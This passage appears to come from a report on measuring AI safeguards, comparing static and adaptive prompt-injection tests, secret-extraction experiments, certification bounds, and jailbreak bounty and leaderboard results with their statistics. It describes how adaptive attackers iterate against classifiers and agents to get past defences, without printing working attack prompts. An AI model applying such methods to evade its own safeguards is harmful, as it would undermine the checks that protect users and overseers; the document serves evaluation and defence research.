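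Private testing also gives companies data to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Developers can also choose to report how many versions they scored before publishing. Readers need that number to calculate even the bound for classifiers fixed in advance.

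### Why the guarantees don't cover attackers

Every guarantee above assumes that the test items and the texts the classifier will process in use come from the same fixed population. In this theory, "adaptive" describes a developer who changes the classifier while the texts stay the same, not an attacker who changes the texts given to a fixed classifier.

A prompt that a user has reworded until the classifier misses it isn't a random draw from the original population. If users can always find such a wording, recall on the prompts that matter could be close to zero even though all the theorems hold.

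Adding the attacker's prompts to the next test set changes the population, so test sets built in rounds need a separate theory. To measure how often the attacker succeeds, a tester must choose each new prompt after seeing how the classifier handled the previous ones.

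## Experiments in which the tester adapts to the classifier

An adaptive test measures how often someone who keeps revising an input can get past a defence. The tester starts with a list of goals, such as actions that an attacker might want an AI agent to take. The tester submits an input, looks at the response, revises the input and tries again until it works or the query budget (the number of attempts allowed) runs out. In a static test of the same goals, the tester prepares all the inputs in advance and submits each one once. The success rate in each test is the share of goals the tester achieves, and the gap between the two rates suggests how much the static test understates the risk.

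A program usually revises the inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the responses, selecting the most promising inputs and using them to propose the next ones.

In a test of a whole system, an attack can pass the classifier and still fail because the language model behind it doesn't follow the instruction. The attack success rate can therefore be lower than the classifier's miss rate, and the tester needs to know the success rate without any defence. If 58% of attacks succeed both with and without the classifier, the classifier made no difference, even though 42% of attacks failed.

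The design comes from research on image classifiers. Adversarial examples are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers published many defences that stopped existing attack programs, but other researchers broke these defences by adapting the programs to each one. Two well-known papers on such failures are *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, gives advice on testing.

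Programs that used little compute were far better than people at finding changes to images that fooled a classifier. Text is harder to search because it can't be changed in tiny steps, and skilled people still often do better than programs. Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has gone back to testing defences on fixed lists of known attacks. They adapted attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them nearly every time, although most of the original tests had reported attack success rates close to zero.

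### Seven defences under static and adaptive attack

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared static and adaptive tests of seven defences against prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated messaging, banking, office and travel tasks. The attacker plants an instruction in something the agent retrieves, and a program checks whether the agent carried it out. The static test applied five published attack templates to 420 combinations of user task and planted instruction. The adaptive test applied six search methods to 40 combinations. The agent ran on one of two small language models, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B.

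The comparison uses the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged over the seven defences, the success rate rose from 21.7% with the static attack to 41.8% with the adaptive one on Qwen, and from 12.4% to 23.9% on Llama.

Only PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers of the usual kind, small models that label each retrieved text as clean or injected. DataSentinel and MELON also flag suspicious text, but by checking how a language model behaves when it reads the text. The other three change the layout of the agent's prompt or train the agent to ignore planted instructions.

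| Defence | Type | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| DataSentinel | Behavioural check | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| MELON | Behavioural check | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt layout | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
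| Sandwiching | Prompt layout | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |

The two classifiers did worse than the average suggests. Their worst results got worse by 35 points on Qwen and 21 on Llama, compared with 14 and 8 points for the other five defences. In the adaptive test, the most successful attack on PromptGuard worked in 23 of 40 cases on Qwen, as many as with no defence. The most successful attack on PIGuard worked in 14 of 40 cases on Llama, also as many as with no defence. Neither classifier gave much protection against the strongest attack on Qwen, but two classifiers are too few to say that classifiers in general are the weakest kind of defence.

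PromptGuard's static results show how a fixed test can mislead. The classifier cut the success rates of three of the five attack templates from between 25% and 46% to almost zero, but cut the other two only from 27% to 20% and from 42% to 31%. The average attack success rate against PromptGuard would have been about 0.1% on a benchmark with only the first three templates, and 25.6% on one with only the last two. The static test has 420 cases but only five attacks, so the result depends heavily on whether the classifier recognises each one.

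Some of the increase from static to adaptive testing is not due to adaptation. He and colleagues chose the 40 adaptive cases from those in which simpler attacks had already succeeded against the undefended agent. On Qwen, even the undefended agent's worst result rose by 11.3 points. Taking the highest of several results also inflates the figure more when each result comes from 40 cases than when each comes from 420, because small samples vary more.

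Averaging over all the attacks gives a fairer comparison, and it suggests that the adaptive attacks were much better at getting past the defences without being more effective in general. Against the undefended agent, the average attack success rate was about the same in both tests, at 33.3% and 32.1% on Qwen and 13.5% and 14.2% on Llama. Against the seven defences, it roughly doubled, from 12.9% to 23.9% on Qwen and from 6.2% to 12.6% on Llama. Against PIGuard on Qwen, it rose from 3.3% to 33.8%.

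This leaves open how much the revising mattered. The classifiers may fail on any wording unlike the attacks they were trained on, as classifiers often do when tested on a dataset excluded from training. A tester could find out by developing inputs against the undefended agent and then submitting them, unchanged, to the defended one. If these inputs succeeded almost as often as those revised against the classifier, an attacker would need a new attack but no feedback from the classifier.

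The two classifiers didn't noticeably interfere with clean tasks. The Qwen agent completed 63.9% of 97 such tasks with either classifier and 61.9% with no defence. These figures don't measure the false-positive rate, because an agent can finish a task despite a false alarm or fail it for unrelated reasons. Under static attack, the agent completed 44.5% of users' tasks with no defence, but only 33.8% with PIGuard and 25.5% with PromptGuard. Blocking a retrieved text probably also removed information that the agent needed.

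### An exact filter for known secrets

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested only whether a chatbot would reveal three secrets written in its instructions. They compared nine configurations over more than 20,000 attempts. A language model wrote ten inputs per round, and the results of each round guided the next. Most of the team work at Swept AI, which sells testing of this kind, and the paper recommends the company's product.

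A program scored every reply for leaks, giving 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words copied from the instructions. A campaign ended when a reply scored at least 0.9, the score for leaking all three secrets, or after 500 rounds. The table leaves out the undefended chatbot, which failed within ten rounds.

| Configuration | Round in which a reply scored at least 0.9 |
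|---|---|
| Input screening (a list of patterns and a classifier) | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Rules repeated before and after | 277 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Exact output filter | None in 500 |
| Everything combined | None in 500 |
| Everything combined except the output filter | None in 500 |

Input screening was the first defence to fail, and it was the only single defence that used a classifier. Each of the five failures comes from one campaign, so the difference between 39 and 49 rounds could easily be chance. The classifier was a general-purpose language model used alongside a pattern list, and there are no separate results for the two parts.

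The output filter blocks any reply that contains certain text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three more times alone and three times combined with everything else, and report no leaks in 15,000 attempts. (Six runs of 5,000 attempts would make 30,000, so the figure may be for each configuration.) They conclude that application code, not the model under attack, has to enforce security.

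The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact text. If a reply contained a secret in any other form, the filter would let it through and the program would score it as safe, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore shows that the filter blocks the strings it was built to block, but it can't measure how often the chatbot gives a secret away.

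The last row of the table also complicates their conclusion. Without the output filter, the combined defences let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attempts, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret repeated word for word would have scored 0.30, so none of those replies contained one either. They leaked the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions.

Even a perfect result for this filter would be little evidence of how well safety classifiers work. Someone protecting a password knows which string to look for, and ordinary replies almost never contain it by chance, so the filter needs no training examples or threshold. Harmful advice can't be caught by searching for a fixed list of strings, because people can express the same advice in any number of ways, and a sentence that is harmful in one conversation may be harmless in another. A safety classifier has to learn the category from examples,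 and it will miss some harmful advice and flag some harmless advice.

The filter's advantage over a trained classifier is that its task is exactly defined. It would lose that advantage if the operator wanted to block every reply that conveys the secret, in whatever form. Deep and colleagues attribute the filter's success partly to its being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same verdict on the same reply. But a trained classifier with a fixed threshold can be deterministic too, and an attacker can still find texts that it misjudges.

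### What an adaptive result has to disclose

**Access and feedback.** A tester may be able to inspect a classifier's internals, see its score for each input, or see only its verdict. Scores make the search much easier because they can show that a revision helped even if the input is still blocked, as when the score falls from 0.97 to 0.91. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the classifiers' scores and verdicts. The search programs in He and colleagues' study received the agent's actions and the attack's outcome, but no classifier scores. A report should also say what the tester knew about the defence's design.

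**Query budget and stopping rule.** After 25 rounds, the chatbot whose rules were repeated before and after the user's input had leaked one fragment in 250 attempts, but by round 277 it had leaked its secrets. Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can make a defence look much better than it is. They also stopped a campaign once a reply scored 0.9, so their leak rates cover from 39 to 500 rounds and aren't directly comparable.

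The success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or goals. If a tester's only goal is to cause a leak and one of 250 attempts does so, the success rate is 0.4% by attempts but 100% by goals.

**The judge of success.** AgentDojo's program can check whether an agent sent a payment, but a person or an automated judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two popular automated judges on about 5.3 million responses, and the attack success rates they gave differed by up to 25% for some attacks. Judges' errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of counting each failed attempt as a success, it has an 87% chance of recording at least one false success over 200 failed attempts on one goal.

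A search program can make this worse by learning to exploit the judge. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen with one of their scoring methods, and checked all their successful attacks by hand. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone introducing a new attack or defence should check a sample of, for example, 100 responses by hand to see whether the judge still works.

A good result in an adaptive test, like high recall, means little if the classifier flags nearly everything. The developer should fix the threshold before the test and report the false-positive rate at that threshold on harmless texts like those the classifier will see in use. For a prompt-injection classifier, these should include ordinary emails and documents that contain instructions. He and colleagues report completed tasks instead of a false-positive rate, and Deep and colleagues don't say how many harmless replies their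 filter blocked.

**Separate goals for developing and scoring the attack.** A tester may search for a separate input for each goal and report the share of goals achieved within the search budget. This requires no held-out goals if the tester fixed the search method in advance. But a tester who tunes the method on those goals, or looks for one input that works for many of them, has to score the result on new goals. Otherwise the attack looks stronger than it is, just as a classifier does when its developer tunes it on the test set.

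### Comparability, skill and access

Adaptive results are hard to compare. Each classifier faces different inputs, so a difference in success rates may come from the classifiers or from how well each search happened to go. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their own figures across defences, partly because the benchmarks differed. Settings that seem minor can also change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one language model with several reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and permitted characters, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

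They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. For classifiers, that would mean testing each one with the same search methods, goals and number of attempts. He and colleagues came close to this by running the same six methods on the same 40 cases for every defence. But with only 40 cases, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%, which is too wide to rank most of these defences.

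Static tests can rank defences wrongly, although their results are easier to compare. PIGuard had the lowest average success rate of the seven defences under static attacks and the highest under adaptive attacks, on both language models. A deployer who expects determined attackers would learn more from the adaptive comparison, even though it is less precise.

Another objection is that the result depends on the tester's skill. On Qwen, the six methods' success rates against PIGuard ranged from 22.5% to 50% on the same 40 cases. Part of that range may come from the budget, which was 80 attempts per case for the weakest method and 200 for the strongest. People can also find attacks that programs miss. On a selected set of challenges, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their public competition together solved all of them. There were more than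 500 participants, so this isn't a comparison between one person and one program.

A high success rate is much better evidence than a low one. A successful attack proves that the defence can fail, but an unsuccessful search may only mean that the tester wasn't good enough or stopped too soon. Developers who test their own defences also have little incentive to keep searching. The defence that He and colleagues propose trains the agent to check its actions against the user's task, and no method succeeded against it in more than 3 of 40 cases. Even for those methods, the true rate could be as high as 20%, and a tester with a new method might succeed more often.

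The third common complaint, that testers have access a real attacker would lack, is sometimes justified. A commercial service can hide its classifier's scores, limit the number of requests and suspend accounts that keep triggering it. Input screening in Deep and colleagues' test failed after nearly 400 attempts, and a service might well have noticed by then. But hiding the scores doesn't help if the classifier is public, because anyone can download PromptGuard or PIGuard and practise on it privately, seeing the scores and making as many attempts as they like.

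Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, because designs tend to leak and a defence that depends on secrecy fails when they do. It seems best to test at two levels of access. In the first test, the tester sees the classifier's scores and has a large budget to look for weaknesses in the classifier itself. In the second, the tester works under the service's real limits, which gives an estimate of how much protection those limits add. Reporting only the second result would hide how much protection would be lost if an attacker obtained a copy of the classifier.

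### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof would not depend on the tester's skill, because it would cover every input in some region, including those that no tester thought of. For images, researchers can define this region as all pictures whose pixels differ from a given picture by at most a small amount. Text has no equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning and even a complete rewrite can preserve it.

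Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, define the region inside the classifier instead. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers x, and the classifier's final layer computes a weighted sum of them, z = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b. A function that always increases with z, called the sigmoid, turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers took the lists for 10,000 texts known to be toxic and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. The lowest z anywhere in the box is

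z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_dl_d, w_du_d) + b

If the score at z_min is above the threshold, the final layer flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and very fast.

For example, a classifier might use two numbers per text, with weights of 2 and −1, b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. If the first number ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second from −1 to 0.5, z_min is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62, so the box passes. Adding a toxic text at (0.2, −0.5), which the classifier correctly flags with a score of 0.71, expands the box. The new worst corner, (0.2, 0.5), has a score of 0.475, so the box fails even though the classifier flags every text in it. That corner may not correspond to any text.

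Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, and every box failed for all three, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. They take this as proof of safety holes. But some of the 10,000 toxic texts had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, and any box that includes such a text has to fail. Running the classifiers on the texts would have revealed those misses without a proof.

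They also tried a probabilistic version, which replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same lists of numbers. It calculates the share of the fitted distribution that lies above the threshold. The next table compares this certified share with ordinary test results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

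| Classifier and threshold | Certified share | Measured recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

The two highest certified shares come from thresholds so low that the classifier flags most harmless texts. At the more balanced thresholds, the certified share differs from measured recall by as much as 31 points, so it probably depends a good deal on how well the bell curves fit. Like recall on a held-out set, it applies only to harmful texts drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so it isn't a guarantee against an attacker, who can look for harmful texts in the uncertified part.

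Neither version covers the conversion of text to numbers, which is where rewording has its effect. A reworded toxic text may fall outside the region, where the certificate doesn't apply. This could happen often. When Kezins and colleagues built a box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic texts, it contained only 23% of another 100 from the same dataset, even though nobody had reworded those to avoid detection. The region also covers only toxicity, so other kinds of harm would need their own regions.

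## Red-team campaigns and measures of effort

In a red-team campaign, people try to break a system in any way they like, usually for a fee or a prize. There is no fixed list of inputs, so a pass rate has no obvious denominator. One participant may send a thousand slight variations of a prompt that had no chance of working, while another spends a week on a single idea. Pass rates also reveal little if every system eventually fails. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with AI companies, Davies reports that the team got past the safeguards of every leading model it tested, although this had become much harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar trend. Organisers therefore report how many hours, attempts or dollars it took for someone to succeed, or the total if no one did.

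### Anthropic's campaigns

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two classifiers that guarded Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one screening prompts and the other screening answers as the model generated them. Anthropic generated much of the classifiers' training data from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get past the safeguards on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

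Anthropic invited 405 people to look for such a strategy and offered up to $15,000 for one that drew answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs, calibrated with the hours participants said they had worked, which may be too high. Participants filed 113 reports, and none of them got adequate answers to all ten questions.

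One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but in a test of the whole system it would count as a failure.

The prototype that red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. The often-quoted figure of 0.38 percentage points of added refusals comes from a later version with a narrower policy on chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues measured that figure on 5,000 conversations and tested the later version's security with automated attacks, which succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

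Anthropic then opened an eight-question demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne, which ran the bounty programme, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system. Four teams shared $55,000 in prizes, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports campaigns against four later systems. The first is Anthropic's own version of the earlier design. The second uses a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. In the third, a smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The fourth, the production version, uses a probe on the model's internal activations for the first screening. Participants again had eight questions,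 and an attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got adequate answers to at least six.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% |
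| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues measured this version's refusal rate on a month of traffic, without separating correct refusals from false alarms. The rate is far below 0.38%, but only slightly below the earlier design's 0.073% in the same comparison.

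The production version has the lowest vulnerability rate, but a single discovery is weak evidence for ranking it first. If it were as vulnerable as the earlier design, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would still be split this far in its favour about 15% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't. The organisers also changed the questions and the prize structure between campaigns.

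A campaign that finds no universal jailbreaks might have found some with different testers. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no such finding for the production version.

Neither hours nor attempts measure effort very well. Participants made about 114 attempts per hour against the production version, or one every half-minute, so many can't have involved much thought. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of prompts from their ten-question campaign on a model without any safety training. Only about 16% produced a harmful answer, so most of the prompts would have failed even without a classifier.

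### What counts as a success

In the ten-question campaign, an answer counted as adequate if it earned at least half the score of an average answer from a model without safeguards. A language model did the scoring, using a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. The result changes a good deal with the rule:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Half the detail, all ten questions | No report |
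| Half the detail, at least seven questions | Nine reports |
| Full detail, one report | At most five questions |
| Full detail, all of one person's reports combined | At most six questions |

Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps.

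Sharma and colleagues defend the stricter rule by arguing that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process required detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But an attacker may already know some steps, look others up elsewhere or switch to a different jailbreak when one fails. The steps also aren't independent, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The all-or-nothing rule fits an attacker who needs help with every step, so it seems better to publish the whole distribution of questions answered, as they did.

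The scoring could also be wrong in either direction. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied, because participants had learned to satisfy the grader. But the prize required only half the detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Bounty programme results are difficult to compare across systems because each system faces different attackers and attempts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, instead ran the same prepared attacks against each system. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) randomly assembled 1,000 combinations of known attack techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They call a combination universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological,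 radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

Testing every combination on all 72 requests in each domain would have taken too many resources, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least four then had to work on at least half of another 24 requests before the full test.

| System | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
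|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

These results are for whole systems. Timm and colleagues sent requests through each company's programming interface, so a blocked attack may have failed because of a classifier, the model's own training or some other safeguard. They also scored only harmful requests, so false alarms don't count against a system.

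FAR.AI's three-quarters rule is less strict than Anthropic's. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak for its production version, but the one high-risk vulnerability in that version got adequate answers to six or seven of the eight questions (75% or 87.5%), so it might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's rule. The two organisations also score answers differently, which makes their uses of "universal" even less comparable.

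FAR.AI's automated graders probably made its rule stricter than it looks. On 600 responses that staff labelled by hand, the graders counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. If these error rates were the same for every request, a combination would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect combination would score only about 67% on average. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four systems, possibly in part because of these grading errors. Universal jailbreaks in biology could still be detected, since ten expert-guided combinations qualified on the older Grok 4.3.

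Timm and colleagues say that these errors don't affect comparisons between systems. But the final labels for the hand-checked responses include no successes from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the sample can't show how many successes the graders would miss on the two systems that scored zero.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a system to resist known or easily found attacks of these kinds. A system that fails lacks protection that other companies already use, but passing doesn't show that a system is secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test leaves out attacks that adapt to the system's answers, which can work better against the strongest systems.

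### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 random combinations without a success, the success rate of such combinations is therefore below about 0.3%. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still succeed.

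The bound holds only for attempts drawn in the same way. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's choices. A tester who saw only the random results would have badly underestimated what an expert could do. The 500 expert-guided failed attempts on Claude and GPT can't be pooled with the 1,000 random ones to give a single bound of 3 ÷ 1,500, because one person chose them deliberately.

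For a bounty programme, the person is a better unit than the attempt, because one participant's messages mostly develop the same few ideas. In Anthropic's ten-question campaign, none of 183 active participants succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate per person. If the 339 participants in the public demonstration were similar, up to about five or six could be expected to succeed. The demonstration had different questions and participants, but one winning team with a universal jailbreak is not very surprising given these numbers.

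Even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A tester who has seen 1,000 attempts all fail still cannot rule out a success rate of 0.3%, which would give an attacker a 26% chance in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. To rule out success over a long campaign, a tester needs to make many more attempts than the attacker will.

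### From a few attempts to many

This formula can go wrong even if p is correct on average, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. If 10% of harmful requests have a 10% chance of being answered per attempt and the rest have none, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker will have answers to nearly all of the vulnerable 10% and no others, but the formula would predict answers to 63% of all harmful requests. Real differences can be large. In Anthropic's ten-question campaign, the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. To extrapolate properly, a tester has to estimate how success rates vary between requests, and a few attempts per request give little information about the rarest successes.

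Attackers who learn from failures push the error in the other direction, because a rate from their early attempts will be too low.

Timm and colleagues extrapolate from their sample to the cost of a search. They imagine an attacker who draws combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on up to 103. The larger number is enough to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

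cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (V ÷ W) × D

Here c is the price of one test, s is the share of combinations that pass the first screening, V is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both stages. D is a correction for near-duplicates, explained below. If a test costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screening, one in 20 passes both stages and D is 2, the cost is $35.

If no combination works, W is zero and the cost is infinite. In that case, Timm and colleagues set W to 3, the same 3 as in the bound above. The $14,200 figure therefore reflects how much they searched, converted into dollars. They give the same figure for Grok's and Gemini's biological safeguards, where the random search also found nothing. The formula includes each model's own prices, so the identical figures suggest a common ceiling.

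The $58 and $278 are simple averages, total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) compares them with the $14,200, although that figure is a statistical bound for a hypothetical attacker. Applying the formula for that bound to Grok and Gemini gives costs of $102 to $206 in the four domains where Grok failed and $307 to $581 in those where Gemini failed. The $14,200 is still 24 to 139 times as high, and the order of the systems stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

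The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by simple averaging ($24) but the most expensive of its four vulnerable domains by the formula ($206). The absolute costs also depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Without the first screening, the median cost over the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

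The correction D raises the estimated effort when the successful combinations share many techniques, as measured by Jaccard similarity, which developers also use to find duplicate prompts. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one idea expose a system less than ten different ideas do. This makes sense for counting the separate weaknesses a developer has to fix, but not for estimating the effort of an attacker who draws from the pool at random. If ten of 1,000 combinations succeed, that attacker needs the same number of draws, on average, to find one, however similar the ten are.

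### Severity scores and attempt limits

Counts of successful jailbreaks treat a minor one and a dangerous one alike. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 that scores each jailbreak separately. Anthropic had released an early draft of its own severity framework, developed with partners, earlier in the year. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains, the Forum's version covers cyberattacks and has four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

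| Component | Part of the rating | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools |
| Capability scope | Severity | How many kinds of attack it works for |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | How easily an attacker can put it to use |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | How easily an attacker can find it |

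The combined rating runs from low to critical, and capability gain limits how much the other scores can change it. A jailbreak that only helps with something attackers can already buy scores 0 for gain, even if it works every time. The graded scale answers part of Willison's objection, because a jailbreak of narrow scope still receives a rating, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would not count it.

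The ratings can't replace measures of effort. Someone has to find a jailbreak before anyone can rate it, and the score for ease of discovery needs some record of how long that took. The baseline for capability gain also rises as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score 2 one year and 0 the next even if the system it defeats hasn't changed. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

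Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA. It sells private evaluations to AI companies but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. One benchmark measures how often prompt injections take over an AI agent within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These again are results for AI agents, not for classifiers alone.

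Success rates measured within a fixed number of attacks are easier to compare than a bounty programme's hours, but they apply only to that number. If every attack on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, its rate would rise from 2.3% within 15 attacks to about 14% within 100. If a few scenarios are easy and the others impossible, the rate would stay close to 2.3%. Attackers who adapt could push it above 14%. Publishing the rate after one, five, 15 and 100 attacks would show which case is closest to the truth, and whether the ranking of two models changes as the number of attacks grows.

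## Test sets rebuilt in rounds or replaced

After a red-team campaign, the developer can add the texts that got past the classifier to the next test set. Some teams repeat this in rounds. People write texts that the current classifier gets wrong, other people check the labels, and the developer splits the texts into training and test portions. The developer then retrains the classifier, and the writers target the new version in the next round. This keeps the test difficult, but each round's texts come from a different population, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable.

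### Two early examples

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used this design for a classifier of offensive chat messages. They began with a BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers for messages they found offensive but the classifier marked safe. From the second round on, both the original classifier and the latest one had to mark a message safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages in each of three rounds and added nine safe messages from ordinary small talk for every offensive one. They kept 10% of each round for testing, so each round's test set has only 100 offensive messages.

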